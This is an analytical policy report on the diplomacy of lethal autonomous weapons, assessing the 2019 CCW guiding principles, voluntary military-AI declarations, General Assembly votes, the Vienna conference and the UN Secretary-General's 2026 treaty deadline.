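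## What did the 2019 guiding principles achieve as non-binding norms?

As autonomous weapons spread, governments made only voluntary commitments about them. The best known are the eleven guiding principles that the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019. These gave the Geneva talks some shared premises, which diplomats still cite. But there is little public evidence that any army changed its weapons or doctrine because of them, and by November 2026 they had not led to any new legal duty.

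### From ten "possible" principles to eleven

The expert group's first mandate asked it to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, says the parties kept the mandate broad on purpose because they still disagreed about what the problem was after three years of informal talks.

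In August 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) also lists the policy options under discussion: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. The principles were compatible with every option, which is probably why governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept them.

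In 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on how people and machines interact. Most states wanted the term "human control". The United States preferred "human judgement" and, like Australia, objected that people could interpret "control" in contradictory ways. Belgium, Britain, Ireland and Luxembourg offered substitutes such as "supervision", "involvement" and "authority". The American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from that year's report, which Brazil and Costa Rica criticised. The group compromised on the vaguer "human–machine interaction".

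France and Germany, which had wanted a political declaration, attached the principles to one that they promoted through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative. According to *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) by Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons policy, this let the two governments argue that they had delivered the declaration they promised, although its content was the same as that of the principles.

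### What the principles cover

Two of the principles are about international humanitarian law. One is that it "continues to apply fully" to all weapons, including autonomous ones. As Article 36 observes, no government in the talks had argued otherwise, so nobody gave anything up by agreeing to it. The other is that states should consider how the new technology could help in "upholding compliance" with the law. This was mainly an American idea, and it supports the argument that autonomous weapons may spare civilians. Article 36 objects that commanders can already comply by calling off an attack, and that "upholding" implies armies have no compliance problem to fix.

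Four principles are about people:

- Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".
- States must ensure accountability, including through a "responsible chain of human command and control".
- Human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful, and how much interaction this takes depends on the setting and the system.
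- Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.

The warning against anthropomorphism is meant to stop people from treating a commander's duty as if it belonged to the machine, as they do when they say that a machine "cannot comply" with the rule on proportionate force.

Article 36 finds a gap in how the principles handle accountability. They require a chain of command but don't limit how much freedom commanders may give a machine. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a large area for half a day, and it destroys an ambulance that nobody expected to be there. The army can hold the officer accountable for ordering the launch, but it is harder to hold the officer responsible for a result that no one could foresee.

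Two more principles cover checks before use. States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, though only "in accordance with" their existing obligations. They should also assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment. Article 36 considered this second commitment the most promising of the eleven principles because it has no such qualifier and because states could extend it to harm that builds up over many attacks.

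Under the guiding principles, states should consider physical protection, safeguards against hacking, and the risk that terrorists or other buyers obtain the weapons, as they should for almost any weapon.

The last two principles protect interests outside the battlefield. Under the first, talks and policies should not "hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses" of autonomous technology. Article 36 replies that the ban on blinding lasers clearly did not hold back civilian lasers, though the group takes more seriously the fear that governments might restrict sales of technology with both civilian and military uses. The final principle is that the CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for the subject, though Article 36 notes that this does not make it *the* appropriate forum.

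### What they leave out

None of the principles prohibits a weapon or a way of using one. They do not define an autonomous weapon, and they omit human rights law, which matters when police use such weapons outside an armed conflict. They also set no standard of human control, so a government that wanted to comply would not know whether a person must approve each target, how long a weapon may search for targets, or whether someone must be able to stop it.

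The word "must" appears in only three of the eleven principles, those on human responsibility, accountability and weapons reviews, and the accountability and weapons review principles tie it to existing international law. The rest use "should" or state a position. Even the principle on human–machine interaction, which comes closest to a rule about control, depends on the "operational context", and Article 36 points out that an army could define that context as broadly as use at sea. A government could therefore affirm all eleven principles and still deploy the weapons it had already planned.

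### Did they change what armies do?

The best evidence comes from 2020, when the group's chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked states to explain how they were putting the principles into practice. Bruun counted 23 commentaries and working papers in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the following year's SIPRI yearbook. Minor, who analysed them for Article 36, counted 30 from states.

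Many of the papers were more specific than the principles. Minor found that at least fourteen mentioned limits on where or how long a weapon may operate, and at least fourteen mentioned technical measures such as recall, supervision or self-destruction. Switzerland suggested adjusting a weapon's target profile to its surroundings. The expert group's December 2025 draft includes similar measures, so the 2020 exercise is the principles' clearest contribution to later texts.

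Kārkliņš summarised the papers in six areas of agreement. Two of these, that humanitarian law applies and that the CCW is an appropriate framework, were already in the principles. Another was that states still had to work out what type and degree of human control the law requires, which was the main gap and remained open after the exercise.

*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a paper by the United States, shows how a government can cite the principles without changing its behaviour. It illustrates the principle on human–machine interaction with testing, training and clear controls for operators, and traces these practices to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It cites the same directive for the principle on security. The directive dates from November 2012, and its last update before the paper was in May 2017, so the 2019 principles cannot have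 caused it.

The United States also used the principles to argue for permissive readings of existing law. Under the principle on humanitarian law, it proposed that the group agree that an army may lawfully use a weapon that selects its own targets, even if the operator did not intend to strike any specific one. Under the principle on human responsibility, it proposed that unintended harm to civilians from a malfunction is "not a violation" of humanitarian law in itself. Both readings are arguable, and nothing in the principles rules them out.

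Later American policy does not suggest that the principles restrained the Pentagon. Hiebert reports that in a January 2026 memo Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI and set out plans to use AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The memo could still be consistent with all eleven principles, since a commander can remain formally responsible for whatever the agents do.

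Armies publish little about their doctrine, so some may have tightened their procedures without announcing it. Another difficulty is that the principles set no minimum level of human control. Russia had joined the consensus on them, and in its July 2026 drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, the drone apparently chose its final target with no operator in contact. Yet it is hard to say which principle that degree of autonomy violated. An attack on civilians would be illegal whether a person or a machine picked the target.

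### Shared premises or a convenient delay?

Supporters of the principles can point out that delegates no longer had to establish that the law of war covers autonomous weapons or that a machine cannot be held responsible. In 2026, Bruun and colleagues still described these two points as core principles on which the group had consensus. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the addition of a principle on human–machine interaction. Even Human Rights Watch (2020), which wanted a treaty, acknowledged that the commentaries had led to more substantive discussions.

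The principle about humanitarian law was a small gain, since no state had denied it. The one about human–machine interaction mattered more because it committed governments that disliked the word "control" to the view that what people do with a weapon affects whether its use is lawful. The later formula of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" builds on that view, and Bruun and colleagues identify this principle as the source of the idea that the right level of control depends on context.

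The principles may also have kept the military powers involved. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists papers from China, Russia, Israel, Britain and the United States. But Russia stayed away from the September 2020 meeting because it objected to holding part of it online, and it obstructed the group's work in 2021 and 2022. Even without the principles, these governments had a reason to attend, because a state that is absent from a consensus body cannot object to its decisions.

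Critics respond that agreeing on obvious points took time away from difficult questions. Article 36 called the repeated affirmation of humanitarian law a "comfortable mantra" that let delegates avoid harder legal issues. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) insisted that states had never meant the principles to be an end in themselves, and Human Rights Watch (2020) judged them insufficient to fulfil the group's mandate.

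They were right about the principles' content, but it is hard to show that the principles delayed a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel rejected a treaty at the August 2018 session that produced the first ten principles, and they would probably have kept refusing without the principles. The pandemic also caused some of the delay in 2020, when the group cancelled its November session.

The principles may have had more influence on governments between the treaty's supporters and its firmest opponents. In 2019, Germany and France wanted to build a political declaration on them. In 2020, France was among the states that opposed starting treaty talks, and it argued that governments could already put the principles into practice at home. By September 2025, both countries were among 42 states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate an instrument, though their statement left its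 legal form open. The principles may have given France and Germany a respectable alternative to a treaty for several years. Their views could also have changed for other reasons, such as the war in Ukraine.

### The voluntary track on military AI

From 2023, governments also made voluntary commitments outside the CCW. These covered military AI in general, including software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets, and did not need consensus.

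The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The launch was at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague, where governments also endorsed a separate summit statement. Summits followed in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

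| Voluntary text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
| The Hague summit, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | 35 at the close, 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

The table uses Hiebert's account of China's position, but *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, does not list China among the endorsers at either earlier summit.

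Endorsements fell less in 2026 than the first reports suggested. Ten more governments had joined by July, bringing the total to 45, according to the list of endorsers of REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). They include Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine, so the text has some support among countries with serious armies, including one at war. The total was still about a quarter lower than at the earlier summits, and neither of the two leading AI powers had endorsed the declaration.

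Türkiye is also on the list, despite opposing a binding instrument in Geneva. A signature on a voluntary text is therefore poor evidence that a government would accept the same commitments as law.

The content had also changed little since 2019. Dawn reports that the A Coruña text has twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. These all have close counterparts among the eleven principles of 2019. A commitment to share information about national oversight goes further, but it applies only "where consistent with national security". UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the summit made it a priority to put responsible-AI principles into practice, which is much the same task Kārkliņš had set the CCW parties six years earlier.

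Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign. If they were right, support for the text depended partly on relations between allies, which have little to do with how armies should use AI.

### Did the principles harden into law?

People who favour starting with non-binding norms often argue that such norms become binding over time. A norm can become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, if states follow it widely and clearly believe that the law requires it. Negotiators can also turn the norm into a treaty.

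The guiding principles show little sign of having created new customary law. Several restate duties that already existed, and governments have said they do not regard the newer ideas as law. In 2020 the United States denied that the treaty rule on weapons reviews had become customary, even though it carries out such reviews and calls them good practice. Both the United States and Türkiye have said much the same about human judgement and control. These statements weaken any claim that states follow the principles because they feel legally bound.

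The treaty route has made somewhat more progress. The principle on human–machine interaction led to more detailed papers in 2020, and the September 2026 elements are much more precise than the 2019 text, even after cuts in the final week. But the principles were only one of several influences on those elements.

The principles' legal status has hardly changed. Digital Watch records that in 2021 the group considered the principles and noted that they "may be further developed and elaborated", but could not agree on conclusions. The next year the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and South Korea proposed a set of "principles and good practices", also non-binding, in a paper published by the United Nations (2022). They meant it as a basis for further discussion and for the "further elaboration of these principles".

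A United Nations transcript shows that, before the expert group's final session in 2026, its chair considered annexing the new elements to the group's report, as the group had done with the 2019 principles. When the group recommended that the parties endorse the elements, it reused the "without prejudice" wording from 2018.

The November 2026 mandate resembles Portugal's 2019 proposal for a non-binding review of how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Portugal modelled the review on the Montreux Document, a 2008 text that sets out how existing law applies to private military companies. Either a document of that kind or a binding protocol would satisfy the new mandate.

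Seven years may be too short for a fair test, since new customary law and treaties can take decades. But if repeating voluntary norms tended to strengthen them, states that had committed to them should at least have become less likely to drop out. The United States led the 2023 declaration and endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, then declined to sign in A Coruña under a new president. It did not have to withdraw from anything or give a formal reason.

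## What did the move to the General Assembly and Vienna achieve?

After the CCW's 2021 review conference failed to agree on a treaty mandate, Austria and other supporters of a treaty also took the subject to meetings where no single state could block them. They held regional conferences, a large conference in Vienna and two days of talks in New York, and from 2023 they won a vote in the UN General Assembly every autumn. This brought in countries outside the CCW and created a public record of governments' positions. It did not produce a mandate to negotiate, and the resolutions kept referring the question back to the CCW in Geneva.

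### What changes outside a consensus body

All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. More than sixty of them are not parties to the CCW.

In April 2026, Austria's ambassador in Geneva told a meeting of Asian and Pacific governments that many countries in their region had not joined the CCW, and that others lacked the capacity to take part in Geneva (Kmentt, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*). Only a few countries are developing autonomous weapons, but Kmentt expects manufacturers to sell them cheaply and widely, so every country has a stake in the rules.

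The agenda can also be wider than that of the expert group, which concentrates on international humanitarian law. Kmentt listed several subjects that this focus leaves out, including the weapons' effect on international stability, their spread to armed groups, human rights law and international criminal law.

Assembly resolutions on weapons are only recommendations, so no state has to change its policy, however it voted. But a majority can use a resolution to ask the Secretary-General for a report, arrange a meeting or convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. Austria and its partners asked for a report in 2023 and a meeting in 2024, but they have not asked the Assembly to convene treaty negotiations.

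### Four resolutions and two rounds of voting

The first step was a joint statement that 70 states supported in 2022. A year later Austria and 43 other states introduced the first resolution, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records Russia's objection that the text was meant to undermine what the parties had created under the CCW.

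Governments vote on each resolution twice, once in the First Committee and again in the full General Assembly, known as the plenary. The same countries belong to both, but the totals differ. The figures below show votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Who voted no | What states asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) | Belarus, India, Mali and Russia, with Niger in the committee only | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
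| 2024 | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) | Belarus, North Korea and Russia | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) | The United States, Russia and Israel, among others | Completion of the expert group's elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against (29 October) | No vote on record by 5 December | The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" |

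Secondary accounts often confuse the committee and plenary votes. *Milestones in the Global Legal Framework for Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a campaign timeline, gives 164–5–8 as the Assembly's vote in December 2023, but that was the committee's result in November. Confusing the two can reverse the apparent trend, because between 2023 and 2024 support fell by three votes in the committee but rose by fourteen in the plenary.

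Neither change is strong evidence of what governments think. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that five countries that had not voted yes in the committee in 2024 did so in the plenary: Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. They raised the number of yes votes from 161 to 166. Small delegations often miss votes, and absences probably explain much of the low plenary total in 2023 as well, since that vote took place three days before Christmas.

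Which countries voted no is more informative than how many did. India voted no in 2023 but had stopped doing so by December 2025, while the United States moved from yes to no. These changes nearly cancel out in the total, but the US change matters more for a treaty because the United States is a leading developer of the technology and can block an agreement in Geneva.

### What does a yes vote commit a government to?

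The move achieved very little, as the wording of the 2025 resolution makes clear. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft that Austria and twenty other states submitted, mentions binding rules only in its preamble, where states are "noting the calls by the Secretary-General" for negotiations on a binding instrument. A government can note such calls without agreeing with them.

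The operative part, which contains the requests, mentions negotiations once, when it calls on the CCW parties to "work towards completing" the elements "with a view to future negotiations". It does not specify when these negotiations would start or whether they should lead to a treaty or a declaration. A commitment to negotiate would have to settle at least some of these questions. The November 2026 conference could not settle them, although 163 states had voted three weeks earlier for the CCW to advance to negotiations.

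Separate votes on individual paragraphs give a better idea of how firm the support was. The United States, Iran and Russia were the states that requested votes on the 2025 text, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists the results. These are the plenary figures:

| Part of the 2025 resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
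|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| New military technology raises serious concerns | 150 | 0 | 8 |
| Human rights law and international criminal law apply, as well as humanitarian law | 147 | 0 | 9 |
| Recalls the Secretary-General's report and welcomes the New York consultations | 141 | 1 | 15 |
| Notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument | 140 | 3 | 14 |
| Asks for completed elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 138 | 5 | 14 |

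The paragraph on negotiations received 26 fewer votes in favour than the 164 for the whole resolution, partly because fewer delegations voted on it. Only 157 did, compared with 177 on the whole text, and turnout was similarly lower on the other paragraphs. The paragraph on serious concerns, which nobody opposed, is a fairer baseline. Compared with that one, the negotiations paragraph had 12 fewer votes in favour, five more against and six more abstentions. So a small group of governments accepted the resolution while declining to support its most important request, but most of the 164 were willing to vote for negotiations in principle.

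Fewer states offer support when the request is more specific. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for the CCW to advance to negotiations. By August, Stop Killer Robots had counted 130 countries supporting a binding instrument, but its count during the November conference was 98. Only fifty states had joined the October call for a strict negotiating mandate. The lists are not fully comparable, because some of the 163 are not CCW parties and others may not have been asked to sign. Still, of these figures, the Assembly total is the least reliable forecast of who would join a treaty.

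### The regional meetings and Vienna

The conferences began in Costa Rica in February 2023, when Latin American and Caribbean governments issued the Belén Communiqué calling for prompt negotiations on new international rules. *Milestones in the Global Legal Framework for Autonomous Weapons* describes several more over the next fourteen months. Luxembourg hosted a conference of officials, companies and researchers in April 2023. In September the fifteen members of the Caribbean Community called for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The Philippines brought together 26 Indo-Pacific countries and six observers in Manila that December. West African governments meeting in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024 also said that a new binding instrument was needed to supplement existing law.

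These meetings helped governments with small diplomatic services to take a position. A country that cannot send a lawyer to Geneva for ten days a year can still join a regional declaration, and its neighbours can then count on its vote in New York. The meetings made the majority larger but did not persuade the holdout states. Most of the countries that signed the declarations neither build advanced autonomous weapons nor oppose a treaty.

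Austria held the largest conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna in late April 2024. *Milestones in the Global Legal Framework for Autonomous Weapons* calls it the first global conference on autonomous weapons outside the UN system and reports about 1,000 participants from 144 countries. That is more countries than are party to the CCW, but the participants included researchers and campaigners as well as politicians and officials, so the figure does not mean that 144 governments supported the outcome.

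The outcome was a summary by the Austrian chair, which affirmed a "strong commitment to work with urgency" towards "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". The summary could be this clear because chairs write such texts on their own authority, and delegations do not negotiate the wording line by line as they do in Geneva. For the same reason, it placed no new obligations on the governments that attended. It also did not set a date for negotiations or establish a body to conduct them.

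After the talks failed in 2021, the political scientist Charli Carpenter argued in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* that a treaty process outside the UN needs a government willing to lead and pay for a series of meetings, as Canada did for the landmine ban. Austria held a well-attended conference in Vienna, but that autumn it went back to the General Assembly and asked for consultations.

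### Two days in New York

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* described the planned consultations as the first talks to include all states. Governments were to discuss the Secretary-General's report on their views, which gave them a chance to raise subjects the expert group usually leaves aside. The consultations were informal, so delegates had no text to adopt and could not start negotiations.

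Kmentt thinks the talks in the General Assembly and Vienna helped the expert group's chair by exposing him to a wider range of opinion while he was still revising the rolling text. This is plausible, because the chair could use ideas from anyone. But he could not keep an idea in the text if a CCW party later objected.

Some governments were uneasy about holding the talks at all. In the December 2025 paragraph votes, fifteen states abstained on the paragraph welcoming the New York consultations, one more than on the paragraph about future negotiations. The 2025 resolution encouraged "further exchanges" and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year, but it did not arrange another round of consultations. All UN members have therefore had only two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons, compared with 111 days of expert meetings under the CCW.

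### The 2026 exchange on military AI

The Assembly also opened a separate discussion of military AI in general, including software that recommends targets. Governments and campaigners met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, under the resolution on military AI that the United States had opposed. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the meeting the first of its kind under UN auspices.

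Experts described military AI systems already in use, including the American Maven system, which helped to identify targets in Iran. Many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and make civilian deaths and accidental escalation more likely. Some were particularly concerned about AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but they agreed on none. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend. Most participants thought more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states prepare options for the Assembly's autumn session.

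The exchange shows a limit of forums without a veto. The United States had little to lose by skipping an informal exchange, since it had no veto there and nothing the others said could bind it. Majority rule let the discussion go ahead without American consent, but the United States took no part, even though its use of AI in Iran was among the main examples.

### How much of this reached Geneva?

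Supporters of a treaty hoped that a clear majority in New York would put pressure on the expert group. Kmentt said the resolutions had set "clear expectations" for it. The group completed its elements in September 2026, as the 2025 resolution had urged. But its mandate already required this, so the resolution may have made no difference.

Growing support for negotiations is better evidence that the move had an effect. The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The votes and conferences gave diplomats regular chances to win over other states. But campaigners were also lobbying governments directly, and the text was becoming more complete, so it is hard to say how many states joined because of the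 Assembly.

The wider agenda had much less influence. In December 2025, 147 states voted for the paragraph affirming that human rights law and international criminal law apply to autonomous weapons, and none voted against it. Nine months later, the expert group narrowed its provision on human control from international law in general to humanitarian law, and removed its reference to ethics. Supporters had gone to New York partly to raise ethics and areas of law beyond humanitarian law. The unopposed vote did not protect either subject in the expert group, where a few delegations could insist on deletions.

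### Why supporters called the Assembly complementary

Austria has consistently presented its work in New York as an addition to the Geneva talks, not a replacement for them. Kmentt argued that no single forum can deal with every problem the weapons raise, and in the same speech said he hoped the CCW parties would negotiate from the expert group's text. The 2025 resolution also urged more countries to join the CCW.

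The sponsors had good tactical reasons for this. Russia had accused them of undermining the CCW from the start, and a resolution that praised the expert group's work was harder to attack on those grounds. It was also easier to support, because the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in 2025 wanted to do so "within the CCW", and some of them might have refused to back a rival forum. The military powers were taking part in the Geneva talks, and the expert group's mandate ran until the end of 2026, so supporters could argue that the group deserved a chance to finish.

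But a majority that describes its other forum as a supplement can't easily threaten to use it as a replacement. When Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in November 2026, supporters had four years of meetings and votes behind them but no conference ready to begin without Russia.

Carpenter had expected supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty to leave the CCW much earlier. She saw it as a place to recruit sympathetic governments, not to persuade the ones with vetoes, and predicted after 2021 that the next meeting about a treaty would not be in Geneva. Governments did meet elsewhere, but only to discuss the subject. Campaigners against landmines had left the CCW after one failed review conference, while supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have stayed through three. Carpenter's explanations for their slowness still partly explain this. The pandemic had disrupted diplomacy, no great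 power was leading the effort, and campaigners disagreed about whether the main problem was harm to civilians or the idea of a machine killing anyone. She also thought the harm was too speculative to mobilise governments, though that reason has weakened since the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

### Is a separate process coming?

No government appears to have announced a separate treaty process between 21 November 2026, when the review conference ended, and 5 December. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW. He thought a separate process, like the one Norway started in Oslo for cluster munitions, would depend on whether the expert group makes progress in 2027 and 2028 and, if it doesn't, whether supporters have the political will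 to leave.

In its August 2026 plan, Stop Killer Robots urged governments to take an intermediate route, Article 8 of the CCW, if they could not get a negotiating mandate by consensus. Any state could send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol. The Secretary-General would ask all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 agreed, the UN would convene a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the convention.

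Supporters may already have enough votes to open a conference under Article 8. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate in August, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 in September. But some of these governments might hesitate to vote for a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States. A conference would let supporters start negotiations and bring in countries from outside the CCW, but adopting the protocol would still require consensus.

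If supporters wait until 2028 to decide whether to stay in Geneva, as Rauf expects, opponents have an incentive to allow just enough progress in the expert group to keep them there. A government that wanted to avoid a treaty could accept more detailed elements, or another extension, and still refuse to make anything binding. Supporters could reduce that risk by deciding before the March 2027 session what result would be too weak to justify staying.

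## Did the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline make a difference?

In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. When the Geneva conference ended in November 2026, governments had not agreed to start negotiating one. The date helped campaigners argue for urgency, but there is little sign that it sped up the talks.

### Concluded or launched?

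The original documents show that Guterres's 2026 deadline was for a finished treaty. Press reports differ on this. One ABC News story says both that he set a deadline "for launching negotiations" and that he had hoped for a binding deal this year.

The date first appeared in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief the United Nations published in July 2023. Guterres recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" to prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. He probably chose "conclude" deliberately, since in the preceding recommendation, on weapons in outer space, he asked states only to "launch negotiations on a treaty" and gave no year.

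On 5 October 2023 he repeated the request with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In the full text, ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they called on world leaders to launch negotiations "and to conclude such negotiations by 2026", so 2026 was the deadline for concluding them. Some of the confusion may come from the headline of UNODA's *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023), which mentions only launching negotiations "as soon as possible".

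Even a treaty concluded on time would not have bound any states until they ratified it, so the deadline was less demanding than it may sound. It was still far more demanding than a deadline for opening talks.

### How the request shrank

Guterres kept to the original version of the deadline for almost two years. He repeated it in his August 2024 report on autonomous weapons, as quoted by Human Rights Watch (2024). In May 2025, he told the New York consultations in a message published by the United Nations that he still wanted "the conclusion of a legally binding instrument by 2026".

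In August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal but no longer set a completion date. The new text, which the ICRC published, refers to the 2023 appeal but not to its deadline. "Negotiations must begin now," they wrote, and named the November review conference as the clearest path to a decision to negotiate. In a 16 November video message to the conference, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, Guterres asked for slightly less, calling on delegates to "move towards negotiating" a binding instrument.

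Three days after the conference ended, the Secretary-General told the Security Council that negotiations were urgent (Deeb, 2026, *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*). He does not appear to have given a new date.

Campaigners adjusted their goal in much the same way. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the 2026 date in July 2023, but by August 2026 it was asking governments to start negotiations that year and allow one year for them, which would have meant a treaty in 2027. The seven governments with the most ambitious plan at the review conference also aimed for 2027, so nobody had a plan to meet the 2026 deadline.

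The General Assembly never adopted the deadline as its own request. Its 2025 resolution only noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument.

### Did it speed anything up?

The best argument that the deadline made a difference is the timing. The CCW parties gave the expert group its three-year mandate in November 2023, weeks after the joint appeal, and support for negotiating on the group's text grew quickly in the final year.

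But the CCW's next five-yearly review conference was already due in 2026, so the parties would probably have picked the same end date if Guterres had said nothing. SIPRI called the end of 2026 a "critical juncture" and gave the expiry of the expert group's mandate as the reason.

Because the two dates coincided, it is impossible to tell from the rise in support which one mattered. Better evidence that the Secretary-General's deadline made a difference would be a schedule that changed after July 2023, a government that cited his date when it changed its position, or an opponent that offered a concession to avoid blame for missing it.

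The expert group kept to its schedule of ten days of meetings a year. The parties did hope to have the elements by the end of 2025, which would have left a year for negotiations. This is the only detail that fits the Secretary-General's timetable better than their own. They missed that target too. By November 2025, about thirteen months remained before the deadline, less than the fifteen that Bonnie Docherty has allowed for negotiating a treaty.

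Nor did the main opponents move towards a treaty, and the United States moved further away from one.

The appeal may have had more effect in New York, although the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons would very likely have passed without it. Four weeks after the appeal, 164 states voted for the resolution in committee, and Stop Killer Robots described it as "a positive step towards the joint appeal's call". But Austria and its partners had been building that majority since 2022.

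### When deadlines work

A deadline speeds up a negotiation when missing it would hurt the negotiators, and it helps most when missing it would hurt those causing the delay.

Canada set a deadline for the landmine treaty in October 1996, when its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 and sign a ban. Canada hosted the signing, other supportive governments hosted the drafting meetings, and the final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. A government that disliked the draft could argue for changes or stay away, but it could not stop the others from signing.

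| Deadline | Who set it | Decision rule | If states missed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine treaty, December 1997 | Canada, which hosted the signing | Two-thirds vote, if consensus failed | A public failure for the host and its partners | States signed on time |
| Elements on autonomous weapons, 2026 | The CCW parties | Consensus | The expert group's mandate ran out | Agreed on the last night |
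| Treaty on autonomous weapons, 2026 | The Secretary-General | Consensus, as long as supporters stayed in the CCW | No consequence | Missed |

Guterres had almost none of Canada's powers. He could write reports and send messages, but he had no vote and could not open treaty talks himself. Even the Article 8 route needed a state to propose it first, and none appears to have done so.

A small example shows why the Secretary-General's deadline put no pressure on an opponent. Suppose a government values having no treaty at 0 and a moderate treaty at −2. It will refuse the treaty in 2026 and again in 2030. Now suppose that once the deadline passes, the other states will write a stricter treaty without it, and that it values this outcome at −3 because of the stigma and its lost influence over the text. It will now accept the moderate treaty. The deadline matters here only because it triggers the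 alternative. If the government values the alternative at −1, it will still refuse, and a powerful state may well see things that way.

Human Rights Watch said in August 2024 that states would have to open negotiations in a new forum to meet the 2026 deadline. Supporters stayed with the CCW talks in Geneva, so only the CCW's own deadlines had any force.

Those did produce agreements in September and November, but mostly because supporters of a treaty, who had more to lose if the talks ended without one, made concessions. A firm deadline in a consensus body can therefore produce an agreement sooner but also make it weaker.

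### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 campaigners set the same target year for AI in general. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", which are bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit in any circumstances.

More than 200 people and 50 organisations had signed the call when it was launched on 22 September, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The organisers later counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations, but no national government is on the list. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü,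 former head of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, signed as individuals. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, which none of the large American developers did.

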